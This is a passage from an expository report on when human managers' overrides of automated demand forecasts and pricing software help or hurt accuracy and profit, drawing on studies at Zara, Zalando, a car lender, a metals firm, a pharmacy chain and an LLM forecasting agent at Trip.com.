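Some changes may also look wrong because a promotion worked later than planners expected, but this is probably not the usual cause. An upward change that was wrong in March, for example, might have been right in April. If such delays were the usual cause, planners should have made few wrong-direction changes in the following month. But a third of the manufacturers' changes that came straight after a wrong-direction change were also in the wrong direction, rising to 43 per cent for upward changes.

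A better alternative explanation is that planners raise forecasts to avoid running out of stock. This turned out to account for much of what happened at the retailer, where forecasters often entered the amount of stock they wanted to hold as the forecast. Suppose demand for a product is normally distributed with a mean of 500 units and a standard deviation of 25. The shop needs about 554 units to have enough stock 98.5 per cent of the time. A planner who enters 554 has chosen a sensible stock level, but if the shop sells 500 units, the 54-unit difference counts as a forecast error in the forecast value added calculation.

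Patterns in the retailer's errors support this explanation. When planners raised forecasts, a formula based on recent sales, forecasts and errors accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the retailer's errors, compared with 16 to 25 per cent at the manufacturers. Such predictable errors look more like routine padding than failed guesses about promotions. Padding still causes trouble, because other managers may read the padded forecast as expected sales and add their own safety stock.

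People also pad forecasts when told not to. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which forecasters took stock targets into account despite clear instructions, and a financial incentive, to predict the most likely demand. The paper's own experiment gave 313 people in Australia and the Netherlands, more than 85 per cent of them experienced forecasters, sales data based on records from two consumer-goods companies. The target was to have enough stock either 85 or 98.5 per cent of the time. People were more inclined to forecast too much during promotions when the target was high. Although surplus stock is a bigger problem for perishable products, whether the product was perishable made no clear difference.

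Optimism and padding need different remedies. A company could correct optimism by scaling down upward changes, but if it did the same to padding, it might run out of stock. To tell the two apart, it first needs to store the sales forecast and the desired stock as separate numbers.

### When the error measure changes the answer

Percentage errors are popular because they let a company compare products that sell in very different quantities, but they can give absurd results when sales are low. Suppose the software forecasts 6 sales of an unpopular coat and 900 of a popular one, and the shops sell 2 and 1,000. The errors are 200 and 10 per cent, an average of 105 per cent. A planner raises the forecasts to 7 and 990. The total error falls from 104 coats to 15, yet the average percentage error rises to 125.5 per cent, because the unpopular coat's error rises to 250 per cent while the popular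 coat's falls only to 1 per cent. If the unpopular coat had not sold at all, the company could not have calculated a percentage error for it.

Percentage errors are also larger when a forecast is too high than when it is too low by the same amount. If the company forecasts 150 and sells 100, the error is 50 per cent, but if it forecasts 100 and sells 150, the error is 33 per cent. The error can never exceed 100 per cent when the forecast is too low, but it has no upper limit when the forecast is too high. This makes upward changes look worse than they are. Taking the median reduces the effect of extreme values, but the result doesn't reflect how large the worst half of the errors are, and some of those may matter a great deal.

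Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, propose a measure that compares each product with itself. For product i, let rᵢ be the average error after overrides, in units, divided by the software's average error. A figure below 1 means that planners helped. With nᵢ forecasts for each product, the overall score is

(r₁^n₁ × r₂^n₂ × … × rₖ^nₖ)^(1/(n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)).

The score is a weighted geometric mean. If overrides halve the error for one product and double it for another with the same number of forecasts, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and the score is 1. An ordinary average would be 1.25, which would wrongly make the overrides look harmful overall.

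They tested the new measure on 6,882 monthly forecasts for 412 products, an extended dataset from one of the four companies, a European maker of household and personal-care goods. Planners had changed 69 per cent of the forecasts, and 71 per cent of those changes were upward. The new measure showed that overrides improved accuracy on average, assuming that every unit of error matters equally whether the forecast is too high or too low. The mean percentage error suggested that overrides reduced accuracy, even with its most extreme values removed. A company that relied on the percentage error might have told its planners to stop making changes that were helping.

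The error measure may explain some, but probably not all, of the gap between upward and downward changes in the original study. Changing a forecast in the wrong direction increases the error on any sensible measure, and upward changes were more often in the wrong direction. It is less certain how much upward changes reduced accuracy. The working paper found that they significantly worsened the manufacturers' mean percentage error, but Davydenko and Fildes describe the published article as finding no significant effect.

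### Promotions

Planners should be most useful during promotions, since a simple forecasting method uses only past sales and cannot allow for next month's half-price offer. Trapero, Pedregal, Fildes and Kourentzes (2013) studied promotions at a manufacturing company. Fahimnia and colleagues summarise the results as showing that planners' changes could improve accuracy during promotions, but were often too large and made the forecasts worse. Feddersen and Cleophas (2024), in *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts*, emphasise another finding from the study, that changes helped particularly when the statistical model did not already include the effect of promotions.

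The two summaries are compatible. Suppose a promotion will raise sales from 100 to 180. If the software forecasts 100, a planner who adds 120 for the promotion forecasts 220. She has overestimated its effect by half, but the error still falls from 80 to 40. If the software has already accounted for the promotion and forecasts 180, the same adjustment raises the forecast to 300 and the error from zero to 120.

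Experiments suggest this kind of double counting is a real risk. Fahimnia and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sroginis, Fildes and Kourentzes, in which forecasters who worked with promotional models often misinterpreted the information and made excessive changes. But people are not always too optimistic about promotions. In De Baets and Harvey (2020), which they also cite, people forecast too little during promotions and too much in normal periods. When they received forecasts that fully included the effect of promotions, these biases almost disappeared and random error fell by 20 per cent. People in an experiment may stay close to the number they are shown, whereas planners in a company also hear from the sales department.

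### Newer records and better software

Studies have found both useful large changes and biased ones since the 1980s. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) summarises a series of studies by Mathews and Diamantopoulos at a UK healthcare company, where overrides improved accuracy overall but introduced an optimism bias. It also describes a 2021 study by Fildes and Goodwin at a UK pharmaceutical company, where large downward changes improved the forecasts but upward changes, especially small ones, made them worse on average. Managers tried to match random movements in sales and made some changes because colleagues wanted a smooth-looking forecast.

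*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combines about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Overrides typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. Results varied so much between companies that an average across them is a poor guide to any one planning department. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the paper, give a range of 16.5 to 84.4 per cent across the datasets, apparently for the share of products whose forecasts became more accurate.

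They also found only weak evidence that planners effectively used relevant information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less informative cues. In a conference abstract on the same data, Fildes and Goodwin mention a large error in the previous forecast as one possible trigger. These findings weaken the usual defence of overrides, although planners may have private information and use it badly. A statistical correction for bias improved the final forecasts, which gives companies an inexpensive alternative to banning changes.

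Most of this evidence comes from companies that used simple software to extrapolate past sales. Many forecasts now come from machine-learning models that can take in prices, holidays and planned promotions. HP combines such forecasts with human review for 18,000 products, according to the practitioner journal Foresight. The old results do not carry over directly to these models. Planners lose the easy gains from correcting software that is slow to react, and they have more opportunity to add a promotion that the model has already counted. But even a better model won't account for an order that a customer has just phoned to cancel.

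A company can at least tell planners what the software has already included in the forecast. Feddersen and Cleophas describe a case study by Vössing and colleagues (2022), in which planners made better changes when the screen listed the factors behind the forecast. Feddersen and Cleophas propose a neural network that goes further by splitting each forecast into a base level and separate effects for the weekday, promotion and holiday. A planner could then change the promotion's effect from 80 coats to 100 without counting the promotion twice. They tested the model's accuracy on retail data, but not whether planners use it well.

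### What weather forecasters learn from each day

Demand planners get slow and messy feedback on their changes. A weather forecaster who raises tomorrow's expected high from 18 to 21 degrees can compare both figures with the thermometer the next evening, and she can do this hundreds of times a year. Her forecast doesn't affect the temperature. A planner who reviews a product monthly gets 12 results a year, and her forecast can affect those results because it helps determine how much stock is available to sell. If people need quick feedback to adjust forecasts well, human changes should improve weather forecasts more reliably than demand forecasts.

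Comparing the two professions couldn't settle the matter, because weather forecasters also have scientific training and detailed physical models. And a forecaster's improvement on an older model is weak evidence that she can improve on the AI weather models introduced since.

Feedback alone may not stop planners from making needless changes. In a laboratory study by Lim and O'Connor (1995), which Fildes and colleagues cite, people kept adjusting forecasts needlessly even though the screen showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. A demand planner who sees a monthly report of her forecast value added may well do the same.

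### Overrides at a car-parts retailer

Accurate forecasts matter to a company mainly because they lead to better decisions about things like how many brake pads to stock. Company records can't show what a stocking decision would have earned if a merchant hadn't changed it, so measuring how merchants' changes affect profit requires an experiment.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha tested how letting merchants override a data-driven stocking tool affected profit at a car parts retailer. The merchants' overrides significantly reduced the profitability of the tool's decisions.

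The result depended on the stage of a product's life. Merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining products. One plausible reason is that a part for a recent car has little sales history, but a merchant may have heard from garages that the cars are starting to come in for repair. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the sales history already contains most of what a merchant could add. Age is only a rough guide to how informative the history is, though. A declining product has a long history but may also have an uncertain future, and merchants did worse than the tool on those products too.

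The experiment is stronger evidence on profit than any of the forecasting records, but it comes from one retailer and one tool. The experiment also suggests a limit to the rule that large downward changes are the useful ones. If planners cut forecasts for ageing products because those products seem to be in decline, the company could run out of parts that still sell.

### Language models that make the adjustments

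Researchers have begun using language models to do the planner's job of adjusting forecasts for holidays and promotions. *Humans vs Large Language Models* (2023), an early comparison, had people and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Bard adjust forecasts, including for promotions. Small adjustments were often associated with larger errors, much as in the company records, but the models tested are now several generations old.

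Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), at the travel company Trip.com, describe a more capable system in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*. A general forecasting model called TimesFM first extrapolates past sales. A language-model agent then looks up holidays, retrieves sales from the same holiday a year earlier and decides whether to change the forecast. It can multiply the forecast over a range of dates or replace the figures for particular days, but it can't alter the sales history or the original forecast. Its instructions require it to make no change if the original forecast already reflects the event, and to give evidence and a confidence level for every change it does make, a clearer record than most human planners leave.

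The researchers tested the agent on ticket sales for one Chinese air route. For the nine days of the 2026 Spring Festival holiday, TimesFM forecast between 842 and 1,449 sales a day, on a scale the researchers altered for confidentiality. The agent found that sales during the previous year's holiday had been far lower, between 347 and 523 a day, and replaced the forecast with one that followed a pattern similar to the previous year's sales. This cut the average error from 857 to 102. Prophet, an older forecasting tool that did have holiday information, had an average error of 507.

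In a longer test of 126 days with four holidays, the agent had the smallest error in every holiday period, but its average error over the whole test was 186, slightly worse than Prophet's 183. The published averages imply that on the 106 days outside those periods, the agent's error was about 205, almost the same as the 204 for unadjusted TimesFM, while Prophet's was about 153. The agent's changes to the TimesFM forecast greatly reduced error during the holidays but not on ordinary days, when TimesFM was less accurate than Prophet.

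The agent also kept notes on its past errors, and the researchers tested whether the notes helped over three ordinary weeks. With the notes, its error was slightly higher in the second week (176 against 172 without them) and much lower in the third (60 against 93). Two weeks of results on one route are far too little data to show that the agent learns from experience.

These tests also don't show that the agent is better than a human planner, because no planners took part. Any competent planner on a Chinese air route would expect sales to change at Spring Festival, and a simple rule that copied last year's holiday sales might have produced much of the gain. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the system on a large scale, that it works mainly with text and calendar information, and that its evidence is only as reliable as its sources.

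Even so, the work narrows what counts as private information. A holiday date or last year's sales during a promotion may be missing from a forecasting model, but the company has them on file and an agent can look them up for thousands of products without tiring. The hotel manager's email about the cancelled trade fair would stop being private if an agent could read her inbox, although the agent would still have to estimate how many bookings the fair would have brought. Only information that nobody has written down would remain private, such as a regular guest's remark that his company is moving its conference elsewhere.

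## What happens when managers change automated prices

Price overrides are harder to judge than forecast overrides because nobody sees how much would have sold at the price the manager rejected. To learn whether an override increased earnings, researchers have to block some overrides in an experiment or estimate how customers would have responded to the rejected price. The result also depends on the comparison price, since an override can earn more than a crude list price but less than a carefully optimised one.

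### Zara's clearance sales

Twice a year, the Spanish fashion chain Zara spends about two months selling off the previous season's clothes. In each country, one manager, supported by a small committee, decides on price cuts roughly once a week. Zara divides its clothes into groups, such as basic skirts, and the manager sets a few prices within each group instead of pricing every garment. Prices can only go down, and once two sets of skirts share a price, any later cut must apply to both.

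Before Zara had pricing software, managers used a weekly report that showed how long the remaining stock would last at the current rate of sales. If the stock would outlast the clearance period, they cut the price. Suppose a country has 600 skirts left at €20, sells 50 a week and has eight weeks to go. The stock would last 12 weeks, so the manager cuts the price to €12, sells 75 a week and sells all 600 for €7,200. If she had kept the price at €20, she would have sold only 400 skirts but brought in €8,000.

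*Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer* (Caro and Gallien, 2011) describes software the researchers developed with Zara to find the prices that bring in the most revenue, even if some stock remains unsold. They tested it in Belgium and Ireland from January to March 2009. In Belgium, the software recommended prices for 12 groups of more classic women's clothes, while managers priced eight groups of younger fashion by hand. In Ireland, it was the reverse. Managers in seven other western European countries priced everything by hand, and their results showed how the two sets of clothes normally compared.

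The researchers measured clearance revenue as a percentage of the stock's value at full price. They estimated that the software raised this figure by 2.7 percentage points in Belgium and 2.6 in Ireland, or about 6 per cent more clearance revenue. The software cut the price of more expensive clothes sooner and kept cheaper ones closer to their original price, rather than simply charging more. Ireland sold only 80.3 per cent of its younger fashion with the software, compared with 89.9 per cent in Belgium, where those clothes were priced by hand.

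The same calculation for 2007, when neither country used the software, makes the Irish result less convincing. Younger fashion in Ireland was already doing 2.3 points better than expected from the other countries' results, although this could have been chance. Only 0.3 points of its later advantage were new. In Belgium, the classic clothes had done 1.7 points worse than expected in 2007, so they improved by 4.4 points. The average improvement across the two countries is still about 2.4 points, close to the published estimate, but nearly all of it comes from Belgium.

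During this test, managers still drew up their own prices. When these differed from the software's, the pricing committee and the country manager discussed which to use, and they usually chose the software's. One exception was in Ireland, where the managers chose their own prices for one group of clothes and the software overestimated sales at those prices by 35 per cent. They became sceptical of its recommendations and, in the following weeks, kept using their own prices for that group whenever the two differed. This resembles the loss of confidence that Dietvorst's group found in the laboratory.

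### Why managers kept cutting prices

Managers followed Zara's pricing software less often once it reached other countries. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, analysed prices in 56 countries during the winter 2010 clearance sales. In countries where Zara owned the shops, managers had to use the software but could override it. They accepted 61.0 per cent of its recommendations, set a lower price in 22.6 per cent of cases and set a higher one in 16.4 per cent. In countries where a franchise company ran the shops, managers didn't have to use the software. Their prices matched its recommendations in 46.4 per cent of cases and were lower in 38.5 per cent.

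Managers often cut prices that the software had recommended keeping. Across all countries, the median recommended cut was zero, while managers' median cut was about 20 per cent. Their bonuses rose in proportion to revenue, so they had no obvious financial reason to reject prices that would have increased revenue.

Managers were more likely to override the recommended price when stock was selling slowly. In Zara's own-store countries, for each extra week that the stock would last at the current rate of sales, an override was 0.91 percentage points more likely, compared with an average of 39.0 per cent. The gap between the manager's price and the recommended one was also 1.25 percentage points wider, compared with an average of 11.6 per cent. The pattern was similar in franchise countries. Managers were apparently still following their old rule of cutting prices until the stock ran out.

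The software's screen may have encouraged managers to cut prices. It prominently displayed stock and the speed of sales because its designers had modelled it on the old weekly report. Managers could also see unsold skirts in a shop, but the revenue lost by selling them too cheaply had to be calculated.

In own-store countries, each additional price to set within a group made an override 2.64 points more likely and increased the average gap by 2.62 points. In franchise countries, each additional price made an override 1.5 points less likely and had no clear effect on the gap.

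Own-store managers already knew how to save work by merging prices. If a manager puts skirts from three price levels on sale at €19.99, she has one price to review the next week instead of three. She also loses revenue from customers who would have paid more for the better skirts, and Zara's rules prevent her from separating the prices again. Franchise managers seem to have saved work by accepting more recommendations. A heavy workload therefore doesn't always make people follow software, because they may know another shortcut better.

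Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that social pressure explains part of the difference. Own-store managers all worked at Zara's headquarters in Spain, where they may have wanted to prove themselves to one another when the task got harder. Franchise managers worked separately at their own companies. This explanation is a guess, and the franchise result is statistically weak, so I would not base a staffing policy on it.

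The study measured how often managers overrode the software, not how much each override cost. Clearing stock also makes room for the new collection, a benefit that clearance revenue doesn't include. Caro and Gallien considered putting a price on that space but found it hard to estimate, and Zara preferred to limit the number of different prices as the sales went on. Managers who cut prices to empty a rack may have been partly right, although the close link with the old stock report suggests they acted more from habit than from a careful estimate of the space's value.

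### Giving managers a figure they could interpret

Zara changed the screen twice to draw managers' attention to revenue. In summer 2011, it began showing them the revenue measure from the earlier test, updated weekly for each group of clothes. In summer 2012, it added the manager's own figure for the same group and week of the previous year.

Showing franchise managers revenue alone had no clear effect. After Zara added the previous year's figure, their adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to own-store managers. The starting level was 46.4 per cent in winter 2010. A manager may not know whether a score of 43 is good, but if she scored 47 at the same point last year, she knows she has fallen behind.

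The effect varied with how often franchise managers had followed the software before. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of managers who had followed it least often and by 5.5 points among the next quarter. It didn't change among the third quarter and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed the software most often. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since people with an unusually low or high figure in one period tend to move back towards their average in the next.

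Zara changed the screen for everyone at once, so there was no proper control group. Own-store managers had helped design the changes and may have responded to them too, in which case the comparison understates the effect. But something other than the new screen could have affected franchise managers in 2012. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call these results preliminary.

Revenue relative to the value of the stock also improved between winter 2010 and winter 2013, as one would expect if the recommendations were good. But other things changed over those three years, including managers' experience with the software, so the improvement can't be attributed to the screen alone. Average adherence to the recommendations was still below 70 per cent.

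### How Zalando sets and overrides prices

At Zara, a manager had to confirm each price, whereas at the online fashion retailer Zalando, the algorithm's price takes effect unless someone overrides it. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes Zalando's system and two experiments in which the company blocked overrides.

Every product at Zalando starts at full price. Later, a forecasting program predicts its weekly sales in each country at 15 levels of discount, and an optimiser chooses a discount between zero and 70 per cent to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Guardrails limit the discount and how far a price can move in a week, partly because the forecasts are less reliable for prices that Zalando has rarely tried.

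Category managers, each responsible for an area such as men's outdoor sportswear, can then propose a different discount. They may have private information about a new trend, or they may distrust the algorithm. Their overrides can only lower a price and apply the same discount in every country. Suppose the algorithm discounts a jacket by 10 per cent in Denmark, where it sells well, and by 40 per cent in Italy, where it sells poorly. If a manager decides that the jacket is going out of fashion and sets a 40 per cent discount everywhere, the price in Italy stays the same, but the company gives up margin in Denmark.

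A second group of managers approves the proposals for each country, accepting or rejecting whole batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only whether the overall level of discounts suits the country's targets. This protects the company from discounting too much in total, but a bad price for one product can easily get through.

Managers overrode about 7 per cent of daily prices. Sales at those prices accounted for about 15 per cent of revenue and 7 per cent of profit, so overridden products earned less profit per euro of sales than others. Managers may have picked products that were already doing poorly, so the lower profitability doesn't show that the overrides were mistakes.

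### Two weeks without overrides

Zalando began with a narrow experiment on the manager overrides it expected to do badly. It used the algorithm's forecasts to predict the difference in profit margin between the algorithm's price and the manager's, ranked the overrides by this difference, and kept the half predicted to do worse. The sample covered 32,897 products in 12 countries.

For 15 days, the company blocked the overrides for some of these products and let the rest take effect. It randomly assigned whole clusters of similar products to one group or the other, so that customers would be less likely to switch between similar jackets in different groups. The category managers didn't know about the experiment.

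A broader experiment followed, with about 650,000 products in eight countries over 13 days. This time, Zalando blocked all overrides in the randomly chosen group, whatever their predicted quality. The table shows how blocking affected products for which managers had proposed an override. For the broader experiment, it includes only products whose overrides had also been approved.

| Overrides that Zalando blocked | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
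|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow experiment: predicted to be worse | +36% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Broad experiment: all | +15% | −39% | −38% | −13%, unclear |
| Broad experiment: predicted to be worse | +15% | −27% | −21% | +11%, unclear |
| Broad experiment: predicted to be better | +15% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The price figures are slightly higher than those in the paper because the paper reports changes in the logarithm of price as percentages without converting them. "Unclear" means the effect could be due to chance.

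Blocking all overrides had no statistically significant effect on profit, but the estimate for overridden products is compatible with anything from a 29 per cent fall to a 4 per cent rise. Across all products, the great majority of which no manager had touched, profit fell by an estimated 3.6 per cent, which could also be due to chance.

Blocking the half of overrides predicted to be better reduced profit by 32 per cent, so some of the managers' discounts were clearly worth making. The prediction was also informative in the narrow experiment, where blocking overrides increased profit in both halves of the sample, but the gain was 58 per cent smaller in the half predicted to be better.

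The 237 per cent gain is large partly because it was calculated from a small base. Huelden and colleagues divide the change in profit by the size of the profit or loss that the products would have made with the overrides. One half of the narrow sample would have made a profit and the other a loss, and the two partly cancelled out. The paper gives no amounts in euros, so readers can't tell how much money the company gained.

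The gain from blocking poor overrides was also much less certain in the broad experiment, at 11 per cent with a standard error of about 10 points. That experiment had fewer overridden products in this half, and the overrides had changed prices by less. There is therefore little reason to expect a gain near 237 per cent from blocking poor overrides at another company, or even at Zalando in another month.

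### What happens to the unsold jackets

A hypothetical jacket shows how profit can rise while revenue falls so far. The jacket costs Zalando €40, and a manager's override lowers its price to €42. In two weeks, 100 people buy it, which brings in €4,200 in revenue and €200 in profit. Without the override, the price is €57 and 35 people buy it. Revenue falls to €1,995, but profit almost triples to €595.

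The company has 65 more jackets than it would have had with the override. If it later sells them for €40 each, it loses nothing and keeps the whole gain. If it has to sell them for €30 each, it loses €650. The two prices together then leave it with a loss of €55 instead of the €200 it would have made. The break-even price is about €34. Fashion loses value quickly, so experiments of 13 and 15 days probably make blocking discounts look better than it would over a whole season.

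This matters especially because category managers often discount products to avoid excess stock. The experiments measured the immediate cost of those discounts but not all of the later benefit. The finding that the better half of overrides raised profit is more reliable, because those discounts recovered their cost within two weeks.

Zalando's managers couldn't raise prices, so the experiments don't test their judgment about products that the algorithm priced too low. A manager who noticed that a celebrity had worn a discounted jacket, for example, couldn't reduce the discount. The algorithm also had a revenue target, and a company that cares about reaching it might reject a policy that cuts revenue on overridden products by 38 per cent, even if profit hardly changes.

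It is also unclear why the good overrides were good. Huelden and colleagues favour the explanation that managers could go beyond the guardrails. Suppose the best discount for a jacket is 50 per cent, but a guardrail stops the algorithm at 30 per cent this week. A manager who sets 50 per cent earns the company more, and this gain can be predicted from the forecast. The company might get the same benefit by loosening the guardrail. But if the manager's override was good because she knew about a trend that wasn't in the data, the company still needs her. The experiments didn't separate these explanations.

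Three of the four authors worked for Zalando, and the paper recommends a measure the company already used for other purposes. Random assignment makes it harder for such interests to affect the comparison, and the authors did report that blocking every override brought no clear gain. But Zalando's pricing managers chose the countries for the narrow experiment, and independent researchers would need the data to check how the company calculated profit.

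### Bargaining over car loans

Managers at Zara and Zalando set prices for thousands of customers they never met, whereas a car dealer meets the borrower in person and can tell whether she is worried about the interest rate or just wants to take the car home that day.

Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin, in *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, studied a US lender that offered car loans through dealers. The lender set list interest rates based on the borrower's credit record, the size and length of the loan, and similar facts. Dealers could negotiate a different rate with each customer, within limits. They usually charged more than the lender's rate and kept the difference, but sometimes charged less to save a sale.

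Phillips and colleagues had no experiment, so they had to estimate how borrowers would have responded to other rates. Raw records can be misleading here, as they are for hotels that charge more on busy nights. When dealers charge more to people who care less about the rate, borrowers look less sensitive to price than they are. To correct their estimate of price sensitivity, the researchers predicted the rate each borrower would have received without bargaining and used the gap between that rate and the actual one.

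The researchers concluded that the dealers' changes raised profit by about 11 per cent compared with the list rates. If a central optimiser had set the rates using the lender's nationwide data, profit could have been up to another 20 per cent higher. For every $100 of profit at the list rates, the negotiated rates earned about $111, and the optimised rates could have earned up to about $133.

As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis for an online lender that didn't allow bargaining. The correction made no significant difference there, which supports the view that it had captured the dealers' use of local information. This isn't proof, since online borrowers may differ from showroom customers in other ways.

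In Columbia Business School's *Dealing in Data* (2014), Phillips says that negotiation adds a lot when the original prices were not set very intelligently, and much less when a company has used its data well. The 11 per cent therefore reflects weak original prices as well as the dealers' skill. The study didn't estimate how much dealers could add by negotiating from the optimised rates.

The estimate for central pricing also assumes that removing the dealers' discretion wouldn't change where they send their customers. Jiang, Wei and colleagues studied several banks that tried to prevent discrimination by paying dealers a fixed percentage of the loan instead of letting them add to interest rates. Rates fell for borrowers with poor credit and rose for those with good credit. Yet the banks lost market share among the borrowers who now got lower rates and gained it among those who paid more.

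This is the opposite of what one would expect if borrowers simply chose the cheapest loan. Dealers probably steered customers towards the lenders that paid dealers the most. A lender that takes away dealers' control over the rate may therefore lose more loans than one would predict from borrowers' price sensitivity alone.

### Quoting for metal

Salespeople at a US metals company also deal directly with customers, quoting workshops and small manufacturers prices for aluminium and steel, often cut to order. The company has no price catalogue, and the same customer may get a different price from one week to the next.

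In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer used 139,869 past prices to model each of the company's 17 salespeople. Each model estimated how one salesperson's profit margin depended on factors such as the order's weight, the cost of the metal and the customer's buying history. It was meant to reproduce that salesperson's usual price, not to find the most profitable one.

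A model that imitates salespeople's pricing can do better than they do if it is more consistent. For example, the salespeople tended to charge lower margins after a day on which customers had accepted many of their quotes, although yesterday's success is no reason to give today's customer a discount. A model that ignores yesterday's results avoids this mistake. But it lacks information that salespeople get by phone, such as that a customer needs the metal by tomorrow.

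The researchers tested the models for eight working days on 2,075 quotes containing 4,142 items. A salesperson first entered her own price. The system then emailed her, at random, either the model's price or a similar message without a recommendation. In both cases, she could keep or change her price before sending the quote.

Average profit per item was $105.11 with the recommendation and $94.16 without it, a difference of almost 12 per cent. Customers accepted 50.2 per cent of items in the first group and 43.3 per cent in the second. Profit on the accepted items was about the same, so the gain came from selling more often.

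Price changes don't seem to explain all of it. Salespeople who saw the recommendation moved their price towards it on 19.5 per cent of items, but those who couldn't see it also did so on 14.1 per cent. Customers also bought more often when salespeople had seen the recommendation and left their price unchanged (51.9 per cent, compared with 45.4 per cent for unchanged prices in the other group). Seeing the model's price may have affected which prices they left alone, but this probably accounts for less than half of the gap. A similar figure from the model may have made them more confident on the phone, or the quotes in that group may by chance have been easier to sell.

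The researchers also simulated letting the models price every quote, which would have raised expected profit by 4.9 per cent over the salespeople's own prices. This is less than half the gain in the experiment, even though salespeople in the experiment ignored most of the recommendations. The difference is another reason to suspect that the experiment's result was partly luck.

The best simulated result was 7.8 per cent, from a program that predicted whether the salesperson or her model would earn more on each quote. It tended to give salespeople the complicated orders, such as those with many items or special cutting, and leave ordinary ones to the model. Salespeople were worse at making this choice. They were less likely to move towards the model's price after a successful day, and one said they were unlikely to follow it after putting so much thought into the original quote.

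### A pharmacy chain gives its managers a say

Store managers know their neighbourhood but rarely negotiate with individual customers. Liang, Wang and Li (2024), in *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, studied a field experiment at a pharmacy chain that gave store managers authority to set prices. The experiment compared local pricing with the chain's usual prices. Gies College of Business' *Discretionary pricing can lead to reduced revenue* (2024) identifies the company as a large Chinese chain.

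Managers did little with their new authority to change prices for two months, then tended to raise the prices of expensive drugs, which significantly reduced sales and revenue. The losses were greater among less experienced managers and in stores with little competition. Managers should have known how much competition they faced locally, but those with few rivals may have overestimated how much more their customers would pay.

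As with Zalando's jackets, lower revenue doesn't necessarily mean lower profit, so the pharmacy result is weaker evidence against the managers than a fall in profit would be. The lower revenue may still worry a chain that wants customers to come back, and patients who stop buying a drug lose its medical benefit as well as a discount.

*Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* also reports laboratory experiments designed to find the cause. Participants, like the managers, tended to raise prices. The increases were larger when they had to click to see how demand depended on price than when the screen showed it from the start. Participants given a list of products to price concentrated on the expensive ones. Repeated decisions with immediate feedback reduced the bias. This fits the larger losses among inexperienced managers, although managers in real pharmacies get feedback more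 slowly.

### Which overrides paid off

The results come from different kinds of comparison, so their percentages don't form a ranking.

| Setting | What people changed | Comparison price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zara | Cut prices to clear stock | Recommendation that maximises revenue | Software raised clearance revenue by about 6% in its test |
| Zalando | Set one lower price for all countries | Algorithm's price for each country | Better half of overrides raised profit, worse half lowered it in the narrow experiment |
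| Car loans | Negotiated each borrower's rate | Lender's list rate | Profit about 11% higher |
| Car loans | Negotiated each borrower's rate | Centrally optimised rate | Optimised rates could earn up to 20% more |
| Metal sales | Quoted each order separately | Model of the same salesperson | Model earned 4.9% more in a simulation, but people did better on complex orders |
| Pharmacies | Raised prices of expensive drugs | Chain's usual price | Sales and revenue fell |

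The clearest difference among these cases is whether people adjusted the price of a single sale or applied one rule to many. Car dealers could adjust a rate to the individual borrower, and metal salespeople did best on orders with unusual features. Zara's managers cut prices because stock was selling slowly, Zalando's managers used the same discount in every country, and the pharmacy managers raised the prices of drugs that were already expensive. Such rules rarely contain anything the software couldn't learn from past sales, and they ignore differences between products or places that the software can account for.

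But meeting customers isn't enough. The metal salespeople spoke to theirs every day, yet they would have earned more on most quotes by applying their own habits consistently. Their conversations helped with unusual orders but mostly added variation on routine ones. The better half of Zalando's overrides doesn't fit the pattern either, because those managers also used uniform discounts. If they gained by going beyond the guardrails, they were making up for a limit on the algorithm and didn't need to know anything about a particular sale.

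Whether an override was profitable also depended on what the company would otherwise have charged. Dealers improved on a list of loan rates that made poor use of the lender's data, but the same changes appeared less profitable than optimised rates. A company that replaces a crude price list with good software should therefore expect some of its most valuable negotiators to become less valuable, even if they are just as skilled.

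The manager of the hypothetical hotel could make both kinds of override for the same Saturday. She might cut the price from €140 to €110 because the trade fair was cancelled, which is a fact about that particular weekend. She might also cut it because she follows a rule of lowering the price whenever rooms are still empty on a Friday. The hotel could test that rule on past bookings before letting her apply it again.

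## How reviewer and algorithm influence each other over time

A hotel manager who has reviewed her software's prices every week for years may still not know when to trust it, because her own decisions limit what she can learn. If she rejects €140 and charges €120, she sees how many guests book at €120 but not how many would have booked at €140. The software then bases its next forecast partly on those bookings, so her mistakes can cause errors in the forecast.

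### Why managers learn slowly from experience

Suppose that on busy Saturdays, charging €140 instead of €120 raises the hotel's revenue by €320 on average, but revenue at either price varies from week to week with a standard deviation of €600. The hotel would need about 55 Saturdays at each price, or more than two years in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It would also have to choose the price at random each week, because managers normally charge less when the town looks quiet.

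Reviewers also learn the results of their decisions late. In the hotels that Garcia and colleagues studied, where recommendations changed about weekly, a manager who sets a price four weeks before a Saturday will see about four more recommendations before the guests arrive. The final number of bookings reflects every price the hotel charged for that night, so she can't easily tell which of her decisions were good.

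A correct forecast can look wrong because someone acted on it. Suppose the software accounts for the cancelled trade fair and correctly predicts that 16 more rooms will sell if the manager does nothing. The manager sees this, phones a coach company and sells another ten. The records show 26 bookings and a forecast error of ten rooms, so she may pay less attention to the next forecast of low demand, although this one was useful.

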